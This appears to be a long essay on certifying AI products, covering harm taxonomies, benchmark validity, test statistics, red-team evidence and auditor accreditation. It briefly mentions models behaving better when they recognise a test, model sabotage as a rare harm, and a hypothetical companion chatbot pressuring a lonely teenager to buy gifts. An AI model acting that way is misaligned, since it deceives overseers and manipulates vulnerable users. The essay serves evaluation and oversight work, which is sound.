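Most of the grades are relative to a reference system built from open models. "Good" means that the chatbot gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference system. "Very Good" means less than half as many, "Fair" up to three times as many, and "Poor" more than that. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, of under 0.1% violating answers. Relative grades are useful for comparing chatbots, but they are a weak basis for a certificate. If MLCommons chose a safer reference system, a product could drop from Good to Fair without having changed.

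Brundage and colleagues use four much broader categories for their audits of frontier companies: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and emergent social phenomena, which can include people becoming dependent on AI.

| Harm | AIUC-1, July 2026 | AILuminate 1.0 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments and other unsafe actions | Third-party tests | Absent | Unintended behaviour |
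| Hallucinations | Third-party tests | Absent | Unintended behaviour |
| Theft of the model | Partly, through access controls | Absent | Information security |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Developer's test results suffice | Test prompts | Intentional misuse |
| Copyright infringement | Documents can suffice | Test prompts | Absent |
| Sexual exploitation of children | Absent by name | Test prompts | Intentional misuse |
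| Suicide and self-harm | Absent by name | Test prompts | Emergent social phenomena |
| Emotional dependence | Absent | Absent | Emergent social phenomena |

The gaps in AIUC-1 and AILuminate largely reflect their purposes. AIUC wrote its standard for businesses that buy agents, so it concentrates on harms that cost a business money or embarrass it. MLCommons wrote AILuminate to test what chatbots say, so a chatbot could get a top grade and still refund the wrong customers. The four categories of Brundage and colleagues leave out the least, but mainly because they are so broad. Someone would have to break down "emergent social phenomena", for example, into specific harms with definitions and tests before a tester could use it.

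### Whether harm categories measure what their names suggest

A list of harms is useful only if a score for "privacy" depends on how a product handles privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined this for five popular benchmarks in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. The benchmarks were HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions, all of which take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI providers.

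Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, an AI judge with instructions on what counts as unsafe. The researchers sent every prompt to 13 open models and kept one answer from each model. All five scorers then judged every answer, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Because the scorers judged identical answers, any difference between their verdicts had to come from the scoring.

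On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked about 97% of the answers unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer marked only 12% of the same answers unsafe, and the other three scorers marked between 29% and 45%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is an extreme case because it counts almost any answer as unsafe. Even without it, a scheme that allowed 20% unsafe answers would pass these models on average with one scorer and fail them with the other three.

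Changing the scorer generally shifted the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings, but the order in the middle was unstable. One model further trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, depending on the combination. This matters for certification because many applicants will sell adapted models of this kind, which are probably also nearer to a pass mark than models whose refusals have been deliberately removed.

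The study then tested individual harm categories with a method psychologists developed in the 1950s to check personality tests. If "fraud" scores measure fraud, different benchmarks should rank the models similarly on fraud. That agreement should also be stronger than the agreement between fraud and other harms within a single benchmark. Otherwise, the fraud score may just reflect how readily a model refuses requests in general.

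| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
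| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The figures are average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Only the top four categories pass the check, three of them by less than 0.01. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the categories are valid for concrete harms but fail for normative and contextual ones. The failure is clearer than the success, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. For fraud or physical harm, the benchmarks agree on which models are safer. But a model that does well on one concrete harm mostly does well on the others, so the scores contain little that is specific to fraud or physical harm.

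The disagreements came largely from borderline answers. When a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, one scorer penalises any substantial explanation, while another penalises only usable instructions. Better judges probably won't settle these cases, because the scorers follow different rules, but they might help with others. The study used small open models and judges such as GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind what a certification body could use in late 2026.

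### Which add-ons testing can support

For concrete harms such as help with fraud, sexual content, malware and dangerous physical instructions, a scheme owner can reasonably base an add-on on tests, provided it fixes both the prompts and the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend using at least two benchmarks for illegal activity, malware and financial advice, because these categories narrowly failed their check. Certificates for concrete harms should also state which scorer the testers used, because a result of "2% unsafe" means little without it.

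A general add-on for privacy, hate or political persuasion shouldn't rest on a benchmark score. AIUC-1's control on harmful outputs gives ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about minority groups, as an example of an industry benchmark. The five benchmarks in the study did not include ToxiGen, but they disagreed badly on the harm it tests. An applicant free to choose among such benchmarks could pick a lenient one.

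Scheme owners can still test for many contextual harms if they fix the context first. People don't agree on what it means for a model to respect privacy, but they can agree on whether a refund agent ever gives one customer's address to another. AIUC-1 takes this approach in its requirements on leaks between customers. The resulting certificate is narrower, but buyers can rely on it within that scope. Where nobody can agree on a concrete test, as with political bias, the scheme could certify that the company has a published policy and follows it. The certificate should present this as a finding about the company's process.

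### An add-on for companion chatbots used by minors

No one appears to offer a certificate for the safety of companion chatbots for minors, though some certificates cover parts of the problem. In 2021, the UK's data protection regulator approved certification criteria for age checks and for age-appropriate design, but these concern how companies treat children's data, not what chatbots say to children.

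Legislators have moved faster. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Operators will have to assess risks before release (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists duties that include a documented risk assessment, age assurance, a published child-safety policy, limits on advertising and data use, and default settings that only a parent can change. These duties could form the base of a certification scheme. However, they mostly cover what a company must have or do, and an auditor could confirm all of them without finding out how the chatbot responds to a child in distress.

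Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027 for AI companions that offer romantic or sexual interactions. The rating will be based on developers' declarations, which makes it a first-party check.

The following add-on is hypothetical. It is for a chatbot that offers text conversations to users aged 13 to 17 and remembers earlier ones.

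"Unsafe for children" is too vague to grade, so the add-on defines three harms. The first is sexual or romantic conversation with a minor. The second is a dangerous response to self-harm, which includes giving a method, encouraging the user, or failing to direct the user to a person or crisis service within two replies after they express suicidal thoughts. The third is emotional dependence, where the chatbot discourages a child from leaving the conversation or confiding in other people.

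AIUC-1's base would not cover these. Its list of harmful outputs includes "distressed outputs", but this refers to distressed language from the agent, not to a distressed user. The test for out-of-scope outputs could even reward the wrong behaviour. A shop's agent should decline to discuss health, but a companion chatbot should not answer a suicidal teenager with "I can't talk about health topics". *ChatGPT For Teens is Facing New Safety Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that independent testers found a similar problem in ChatGPT, which blocked many harmful requests but sometimes failed to recognise when teenagers needed outside help.

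The user here is usually the victim and isn't trying to trick anyone, whereas most misuse tests treat the user as an attacker. The company contributes through its design, for example by giving the chatbot an affectionate personality or rewarding long conversations. The harm can develop over weeks, with hints spread across many sessions. Children also lie about their age, so a 14-year-old may be using an adult account while mentioning homework and a maths teacher.

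The test set needs long conversations with the chatbot's memory switched on, rather than single prompts. Some conversations contain a direct request for sexual content or for a method of self-harm. In others, a user mentions trouble sleeping, then gives away a favourite possession, and a few sessions later says goodbye. In a third group, a user on an adult account gives increasingly clear signs of being a child. The test set also needs ordinary conversations, such as a pupil asking for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, so that testers notice if the chatbot treats every mention of death as an emergency. Adults or AI systems play the children, and the scheme owner keeps part of the set secret.

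Age checks and parental settings need separate tests. McConvey (2026), in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, describes age checks as part of the new California package, so companies will have to build them anyway. An auditor can try to get past the age checks and, separately, test whether a child's account can change the default parental settings.

**The pass rule.** Each harm needs its own limit. Suppose that testers run 1,000 conversations, 600 about sexual content and 400 about self-harm, and find 2 failures in the first group and 28 in the second. The overall failure rate is 3%, which may sound tolerable, but the chatbot failed in 7% of the conversations about self-harm. The rule could fail the product outright if it ever supplies a method or encourages suicide, allow a small rate of missed warning signs, and set a further limit on false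 alarms in ordinary conversations. (How many conversations the testers need is a matter for the next section.)

The rule also has to specify who or what scores the conversations. Two clinicians could grade a sample independently, and an AI judge could grade the rest only if its grades match theirs on that sample. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend similar checks, which testers should repeat as chatbots' answers change. If the clinicians often disagree with each other, the definition needs more work before anyone issues a certificate.

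The audit team needs a clinician who works with adolescents, a child-protection specialist, and testers with experience of long conversations. It may also need legal permission for some tests. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce images of child abuse, because the law on such images made testing legally risky. An auditor without that permission should leave image generation out of the certificate and state the omission plainly.

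Certificates can't be equally strong for all three harms. Sexual content is fairly concrete, so graders should mostly agree on it. Self-harm is only partly concrete, because methods are easy to recognise but veiled warnings are not. The benchmark study is of limited help here because it covered neither children nor conversations that unfold over weeks.

Emotional dependence is the hardest of the three. Testers can check whether the chatbot pleads with a user who says goodbye, but they can't establish before release whether a 15-year-old will have stopped seeing friends by spring. Only evidence from use could show that. A certificate might therefore read:

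> Version 5.2 of the companion chatbot, with its default settings for ages 13 to 17, met the limits for sexual content and for responses to self-harm in tests that ended on 1 November 2026. Auditors also examined its age checks and parental settings. This certificate does not cover emotional dependence, images or voice calls.

### Harms between add-ons

Suppose this chatbot also sells virtual gifts. A payments add-on would test whether the user authorised each purchase, and the add-on for minors would test the conversations. If the chatbot tells a lonely 14-year-old that it will be sad without a $20 gift, and the child taps "buy", the chatbot might pass both tests, because the child authorised the payment and the conversation contained no sex or self-harm. Add-ons can also miss harm to people outside the conversation. If a teenager uses the chatbot to write cruel messages to a classmate,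 an add-on that protects users would miss the harm because the classmate isn't a user.

Products combine capabilities faster than scheme owners can write requirements, so more add-ons won't close every gap. A better remedy is for the common base to require the applicant and the auditor to list the harms the product could foreseeably cause and match each one to an add-on before testing begins. Harms with no matching add-on would get a custom test or appear on the certificate as exclusions. AIUC-1 could already fit this step into its risk taxonomy and customer-defined tests, but the applicant writes the taxonomy. The scheme owner could set a minimum for each type of product, so that a companion chatbot open to teenagers couldn't get a certificate without the add-on for minors.

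### Badges that seem to cover more

Buyers see a certification badge long before its exclusions, if they see the exclusions at all. According to Bramwell, AICPA and AIUC describe their joint offering as the "first comprehensive, independent review" of business risk from AI systems and agents. Readers will probably remember the word "comprehensive", but the review is limited to business risk. A child's dependence on a chatbot may never hurt the company's business, in which case reviewers would have no particular reason to look for it.

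A certified platform can cause similar confusion. Limebear writes that companies building agents on ElevenLabs' certified platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it went on to certify its own voice agent, which took four weeks. Another company could rely on the platform's certificate alone, even though the remaining requirements may well include those specific to its own agent. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to warn banks that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

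The simplest fix is to print the add-ons on the badge, listing both the harms that auditors tested and the main foreseeable harms they didn't. A parent could then see "sexual content: tested; emotional dependence: not tested" before handing a child the phone. Sellers have little reason to disclose untested harms, so scheme owners would have to make this a condition of using the badge.

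## How many tests a pass needs

A badge reading "sexual content: tested" doesn't show whether the product was tested in ten conversations or ten thousand. The number matters even if every conversation goes well, because a product that rarely fails will usually pass a short test. A chatbot that fails in one conversation out of 50 has an 82% chance of completing ten conversations without a failure.

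### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a fraction p of the refund agent's conversations end in a wrong payment, and that testers hold n conversations with it, each independent of the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest value they can't rule out solves this equation:

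> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of successful operations as proof that a technique is safe.

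After 299 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. After 5,000 it is 0.06%, so the agent could still make up to about 600 wrong payments per million conversations. At $200 each, that is $120,000. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that.

The 5% means that an agent above the bound would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent with a clean result has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how good such agents usually are. If 100 agents that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time take the 299-test exam, about five will pass. Each of these is a false pass, meaning that the product is certified for a claim it doesn't meet.

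The bound applies to each harm separately. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests for its voice agents. If AIUC spread them evenly across the 14 risk categories, each category got about 417. Even with no failures, 417 tests could not rule out a failure rate of 0.7% in each category, or about 7,000 failures per million conversations. Limebear writes that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category and that the certified company gets a full breakdown, so a buyer can ask for the number of failures.

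### Test conversations and real ones

These bounds hold for real customers only if the test conversations resemble theirs. Adversarial tests are designed to differ from ordinary use, so their results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

If the agent gives in to 1% of attacks, but only one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, attackers get ten wrong payments per million conversations, not 10,000. But the testers may use old attacks that the developer has already trained the agent to resist, while real fraudsters invent new tricks and repeat whichever ones work, so an agent could pass every test and still lose money every day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in use.

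Kaur also compared two popular test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the tests are to real attacks.

A scheme should therefore report two results, one from conversations modelled on a sample of the agent's real traffic and one from attacks. Testers should convert only the first into failures per million.

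### How far a clean result should change a buyer's mind

The rule of three gives a ceiling on the failure rate. Kaur instead compares two possible products, a worse one with failure rate p and a better one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the worse product divided by the chance of one from the better product:

> likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

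A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the better product. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worse product fails once in 1,000 prompts, a clean result on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.77. For a buyer who started with even odds, that result lowers the chance of having the worse product from 50% to about 44%. If the worse product fails once in 100 prompts, the same result lowers that chance to about 7%.

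How low the ratio should be depends on the cost of a mistake. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, needs a ratio of 0.01. One row of Kaur's tables gives the number of clean tests this takes:

| Failure rate of the worse product | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests needed | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

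The first entry is ln 0.01 divided by ln(0.99/0.995), rounded up. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many tests.

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent tests. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, passing all of them wouldn't even halve the odds that the product is the worse one. By the regulator's stricter standard, the limit is about 9 in 100,000. Both limits depend on Kaur's assumptions. Comparing the worse product with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, would roughly halve the number of tests needed. Cheaper AI should raise the feasible maximum, though writing a million different tests is harder than running them.

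For common failures, with rates around 1%, the same arithmetic supports Kaur's argument that critics go too far when they call benchmarks nearly worthless. Ranking products takes more testing than certifying one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per product to have an 80% chance of detecting that a product with a 0.5% failure rate fails less often than one with a 1% rate.

### Attack success and discrimination

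Testers can also get more evidence from each attempt. Red teams, who play the attacker, usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful result. Kaur shows why a high rate isn't enough.

Suppose a red team spends a week trying to make the refund agent pay a fraudster, and such a team breaks 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about failures at a rate of one in 1,000. A second team also breaks 90% of unsafe agents, but it reports breaking 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts a rude reply as a success. If this team fails, the ratio is only two thirds. Five failed campaigns by the second team are weaker evidence of safety than one by the first.

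These percentages are illustrative. To measure how often the team breaks unacceptable agents, the software company could supply a deliberately weakened agent that skips the check on who placed an order, and the certification body could include it among the agents the team attacks. Measuring how often the team breaks acceptable agents is harder, because someone first has to establish that an agent is acceptable.

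Each campaign counts as one test, even if it includes a hundred messages, because an attacker chooses each message based on the last reply. Counting the messages separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Corrections to the count

**Similar prompts.** Test writers often produce ten versions of one request by changing the name and the product. An agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too, so the ten provide less evidence than ten different requests would. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 tests count as about 2,600, and the bound rises from 600 to about 1,140 failures per million. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modeling the correlation statistically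 where it matters.

If an AI judge catches only 90% of wrong payments, the detected failure rate is 0.9p, so the equation becomes (1 − 0.9p)^n = 0.05 and the bound becomes 3/(0.9n). For 5,000 clean tests, this raises the bound from 600 to about 670 per million. That correction is fairly small, but real graders can miss a much larger share of failures.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The agent's faults included adding items that nobody had ordered and mishandling customers' confirmations. In a later set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the company hadn't connected the judge's notes to the check. The check failed a conversation only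 if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. This is one company's mistake, not a typical error rate. But if a check catches nothing, the bound is 3 divided by zero, so no number of clean results proves anything.

Graders also flag good answers. MLCommons gives its evaluator's error rates as 17.1% for "false safe" and 29.7% for "false unsafe". If the second figure is the share of acceptable answers that the evaluator flags, a flawless product would collect about 89 false alarms in 299 tests, so people have to review the flags before anyone applies a strict limit. Where there are too many to review, testers can use a formula from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), written here for failures:

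> true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of answers, the estimated failure rate, corrected for the grader's errors, is 1.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unreliable when the grader is poor or when testers measure its error rates on one model and apply them to another.

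**Repeated attempts.** An agent with a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Limebear describes AIUC-1's normal sequence as finding gaps, fixing them, testing and then auditing. Fixing faults is a good reason for a retest, but the second test needs new prompts, because the company could have fixed only the agent's responses to the old ones. MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for its official test. A scheme can also require more clean tests per attempt. If it allows five attempts and aims for a total false-pass risk of about 5%, each attempt needs 459 clean tests instead of 299 to support a 1% bound on the failure rate.

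Finally, none of these calculations holds if a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves better than it would in use.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents can have the same average failure rate of 1% but fail in different ways. One has a 1% chance of failing on any request, so a fraudster who makes the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. The other always fails on a particular 1% of requests, so once a fraudster finds one of them, it works every time in every shop that uses the agent. Testers who make each request only once can't tell the two agents apart.

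*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The 544 questions came in 136 groups of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

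| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when every answer must be right. Refusals count as failures and explain 4.4 points of Claude's lower score. The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

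When GPT-6.2 Astra failed a question, it usually failed it on every try. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were 83.6% and 52.6%, so many of its failures were on questions it answered correctly on another try.

A certificate needs the stricter measure because a shop leaves the agent to work unattended, and fraudsters can try again as often as they like. But the exam's figures shouldn't go into a certificate. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, and the exam didn't test agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using 15 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.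 Those models are now old, and reliability may since have caught up somewhat. Claude Fable's score on the exam's stricter measure rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

Repeating each prompt can also miss rare unsafe answers. Testers who draw ten answers per prompt will almost never see an unsafe answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, 2025).

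### Writing a pass rule

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the product's failure rate and compare it with that limit. Setting the limit first stops anyone from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. AIUC would let each buyer decide how much risk is acceptable, but then "certified" would have no common meaning. The scheme owner should set a minimum standard, and buyers with more at stake can demand a stricter one, since an agent that can pay out $20,000 needs a stricter limit than one that can pay out $200.

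The limit should apply to the upper confidence bound on the violation rate, not to the observed rate. MLCommons gives its top grade to chatbots with under 0.1% violating answers. A chatbot with 12 violations on 12,000 prompts has an observed rate of 0.1%, but its true rate could be 0.16%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, testers could accept at most six violations.

The rule also has to be fair to good products. Suppose that the limit is one failure in 1,000, and that a good agent fails once in 10,000:

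| Failures allowed | Independent tests needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% |

An agent at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing in every row, so allowing no failures is no stricter for that agent. It mainly means fewer tests are needed, but it fails a quarter of the good agents. Good agents are more likely to fail as the number of harms tested grows. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 14 independent categories has only a 65% chance of passing them all.

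The corrections then increase the number of tests. With one failure allowed, a grader that catches 90% of failures raises 4,740 tests to about 5,270. Grouping the tests in fours, with a correlation of 0.2 (the top of the range that Kelly and colleagues found among the 12 best models), raises this to about 8,430. Allowing two attempts brings it to roughly 9,900. A rule for the refund agent might therefore read:

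Testers hold 10,000 new conversations with the agent, modelled on real ones. To pass, the agent must make at most one wrong payment and approve at least 95% of valid requests. People review every conversation that the AI judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Testers also make 200 invalid requests 20 times each, and the agent fails if any of them succeeds more than once. Two red teams that have each broken a weakened version of the agent then attack the agent itself for a week, and it fails if either team obtains a payment. The company may take the test twice, and the certificate gives the number of attempts.

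Testers have to set the number of conversations beforehand, because otherwise they could stop while the results look good. The rule also keeps wrong payments separate from the approval rate, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score for the same reason. The certification body should publish the numbers of tests and failures. Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers found exact figures for both in only one.

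### Harms too rare to count

Testing alone becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. In aviation, according to Levy and Perl, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once per billion hours. Demonstrating that only by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation authorities instead rely heavily on analysis of the design and a traceable record of how engineers developed it.

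The AI harms most likely to need other evidence are help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and sabotage by the model. Kaur doesn't claim that any of them falls below the limit of 1.4 in 100,000, because nobody knows their rates. But even a rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures in a billion conversations, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

For weapons and cyberattacks, evaluators can test whether the model has the dangerous ability. They switch off its filters, give skilled people time to draw the ability out, and compare how far people get on a harmless substitute task with and without the model. If the model still can't help, that is much better evidence for a pass than thousands of refusals. One reproducible success shows that the ability exists, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

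In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal signals to find the continuations of a given prompt that are most likely to be harmful. This search yields a proven minimum for the chance of harmful output, even when that chance is extremely small. A certification body could fail a model on this evidence but couldn't pass one, because a low minimum doesn't show that the true chance is low.

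The strongest evidence, where available, comes from limits outside the model. The refund agent's worst plausible failure is to empty the shop's payment account. No feasible number of test conversations without a failure can rule that out, but the shop's payment system can refuse to send more than $2,000 a day, whatever the agent requests. An auditor can check that setting and try to exceed the limit in an afternoon.

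## How auditors are accredited

To check the shop's $2,000 daily limit, an auditor has to understand how agents connect to payment systems and be free to report that the limit failed. A buyer can rarely judge either from a certificate. In most countries anybody can call themselves an AI auditor, so buyers need someone else to check the auditor first. Accreditation is the established way to do this. It already works for certificates about how companies manage AI, but it has hardly begun for tests of AI products, where several other ways of checking auditors are competing.

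### From application to suspension

National accreditation bodies follow their own international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Suppose a firm with 40 auditors wants accreditation to certify customer-service agents like the refund agent.

The firm applies for accreditation in a particular activity, naming the standard, the certification scheme and the offices involved. Before going further, the accreditation body must confirm that it has assessors who can judge the work, which is difficult with AI. While its first applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 were still waiting, UKAS formed a technical committee to define good certification of AI management systems and contracted outside specialists.

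Assessors then review the firm's documents to see how it qualifies its auditors, calculates the length of an audit, decides who may sign a certificate, and handles conflicts of interest. For a private scheme such as AIUC-1, the accreditation body would also have to decide whether the scheme itself is suitable, for instance whether two competent auditors would interpret its requirements the same way.

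The assessors interview staff at the firm's office and go through finished files. If the firm has certified an agent that can make payments, they can ask who on the team knew how to test its tool permissions. They can also check that different people carried out the audit and decided on the certificate, as the standards require.

The next step is the witnessed audit, in which an assessor accompanies the firm's auditors to a client and watches without helping. By September 2025, UKAS was witnessing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. This is the only step at which an assessor sees auditors at work, but it covers few of them. If four of the firm's 40 auditors are incompetent and the assessor watches four chosen at random, there is a 64% chance of missing all the incompetent ones. The auditors also know they are being watched, so they may work more carefully than usual. Finished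 audit files are a useful complement because the auditors wrote them without an assessor present.

After the firm corrects the faults that the assessors found, someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to accredit the firm. A schedule lists the standard, scheme and offices that the accreditation covers. A buyer should read the schedule, because a firm accredited to audit management systems can truthfully call itself "accredited" while selling product tests that no accreditation body has looked at.

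Scopes can also be very broad. *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, does not divide accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 into sectors. A firm that has only audited online shops could therefore get the same scope as one that audits hospitals. The first firm would still have to show that its auditors understand each client's technology and legal duties, but a buyer can't tell from the scope whether they do.

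Accreditation has to be renewed. Under ISO/IEC 17011, a cycle lasts at most five years, with no more than two years between on-site assessments. UKAS normally visits every year and carries out a full reassessment every fourth year. If a firm no longer meets the requirements, the accreditation body can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it. Clients that want to keep an accredited certificate then have to move to another certification body, even if they have done nothing wrong, because the evidence behind their certificates came from auditors whose competence is now in doubt.

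### What each standard demands

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for bodies that certify management systems. A certification body must define the competence needed for each audit and allow enough time for it. It may not offer consultancy on management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client's system.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, separates evaluating a product from deciding whether to certify it. A certification body may outsource testing to a laboratory, but it remains responsible for the decision and must make sure the laboratory is competent.

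ISO/IEC 17025 applies to the laboratory. It requires methods that suit their purpose, an estimate of the uncertainty in the results where applicable, and regular checks that the results are valid. For the refund agent, assessors could ask for the AI judge's error rates and for proof that the red team can break a deliberately weakened agent. This evidence determines how much a buyer can conclude from a clean result, so they would probably learn more about an AI product test from ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation than from either of the other two. Sellers of AI certificates mention this accreditation least of the three.

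### ISO/IEC 42006 and the length of an audit

None of these standards was written specifically for AI. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Both the certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them use it. ISO says that schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065 can also incorporate it.

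In its criteria for applying the supplement, India's accreditation body, NABCB, requires certification bodies to specify what their staff must know about the technical, legal and regulatory developments that affect each client. Staff need more than general auditing experience, and each certification body must qualify them before they start work and monitor them afterwards.

The supplement's rules on audit time distinguish between clients that produce AI, develop or provide it, use it, or do several of these. In the refund example, the shop has only one agent and a returns policy to examine, while the model developer has training data, several models and perhaps thousands of staff. NABCB requires a procedure for calculating the days needed for first audits, surveillance, recertification and special audits, including for companies with several sites.

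Minimum audit times matter because a buyer sees the same certificate whether the audit took two days or twelve. Without them, a certification body could win clients by offering the shortest audit. But they don't control how auditors use the time, so a long audit can still consist of reading policies.

The impartiality rules come mainly from the base standard. They include a ban on consulting for the companies a firm certifies and a requirement that someone other than the auditors make the certification decision. These rules apply equally to AI. A firm that wrote the software company's AI risk policy shouldn't certify that policy, however well its staff understand language models.

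### UKAS's first seven bodies and BSI's three accreditations

In September 2025, UKAS named the first seven certification bodies close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 were working through their applications. ISO had published the standard almost two years earlier, in December 2023. In the meantime, companies could buy certificates from bodies that were accredited elsewhere or not accredited at all.

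The delay was partly unavoidable. An assessor has to witness real audits, so an applicant needs clients who are willing to be audited before it is accredited. UKAS also had to work out what made a good audit while it was judging the first ones. The standard covered management, which accreditation bodies have dealt with for decades. Accrediting laboratories that test AI agents by attacking them will probably be harder, because attacks change much faster than audit procedures do.

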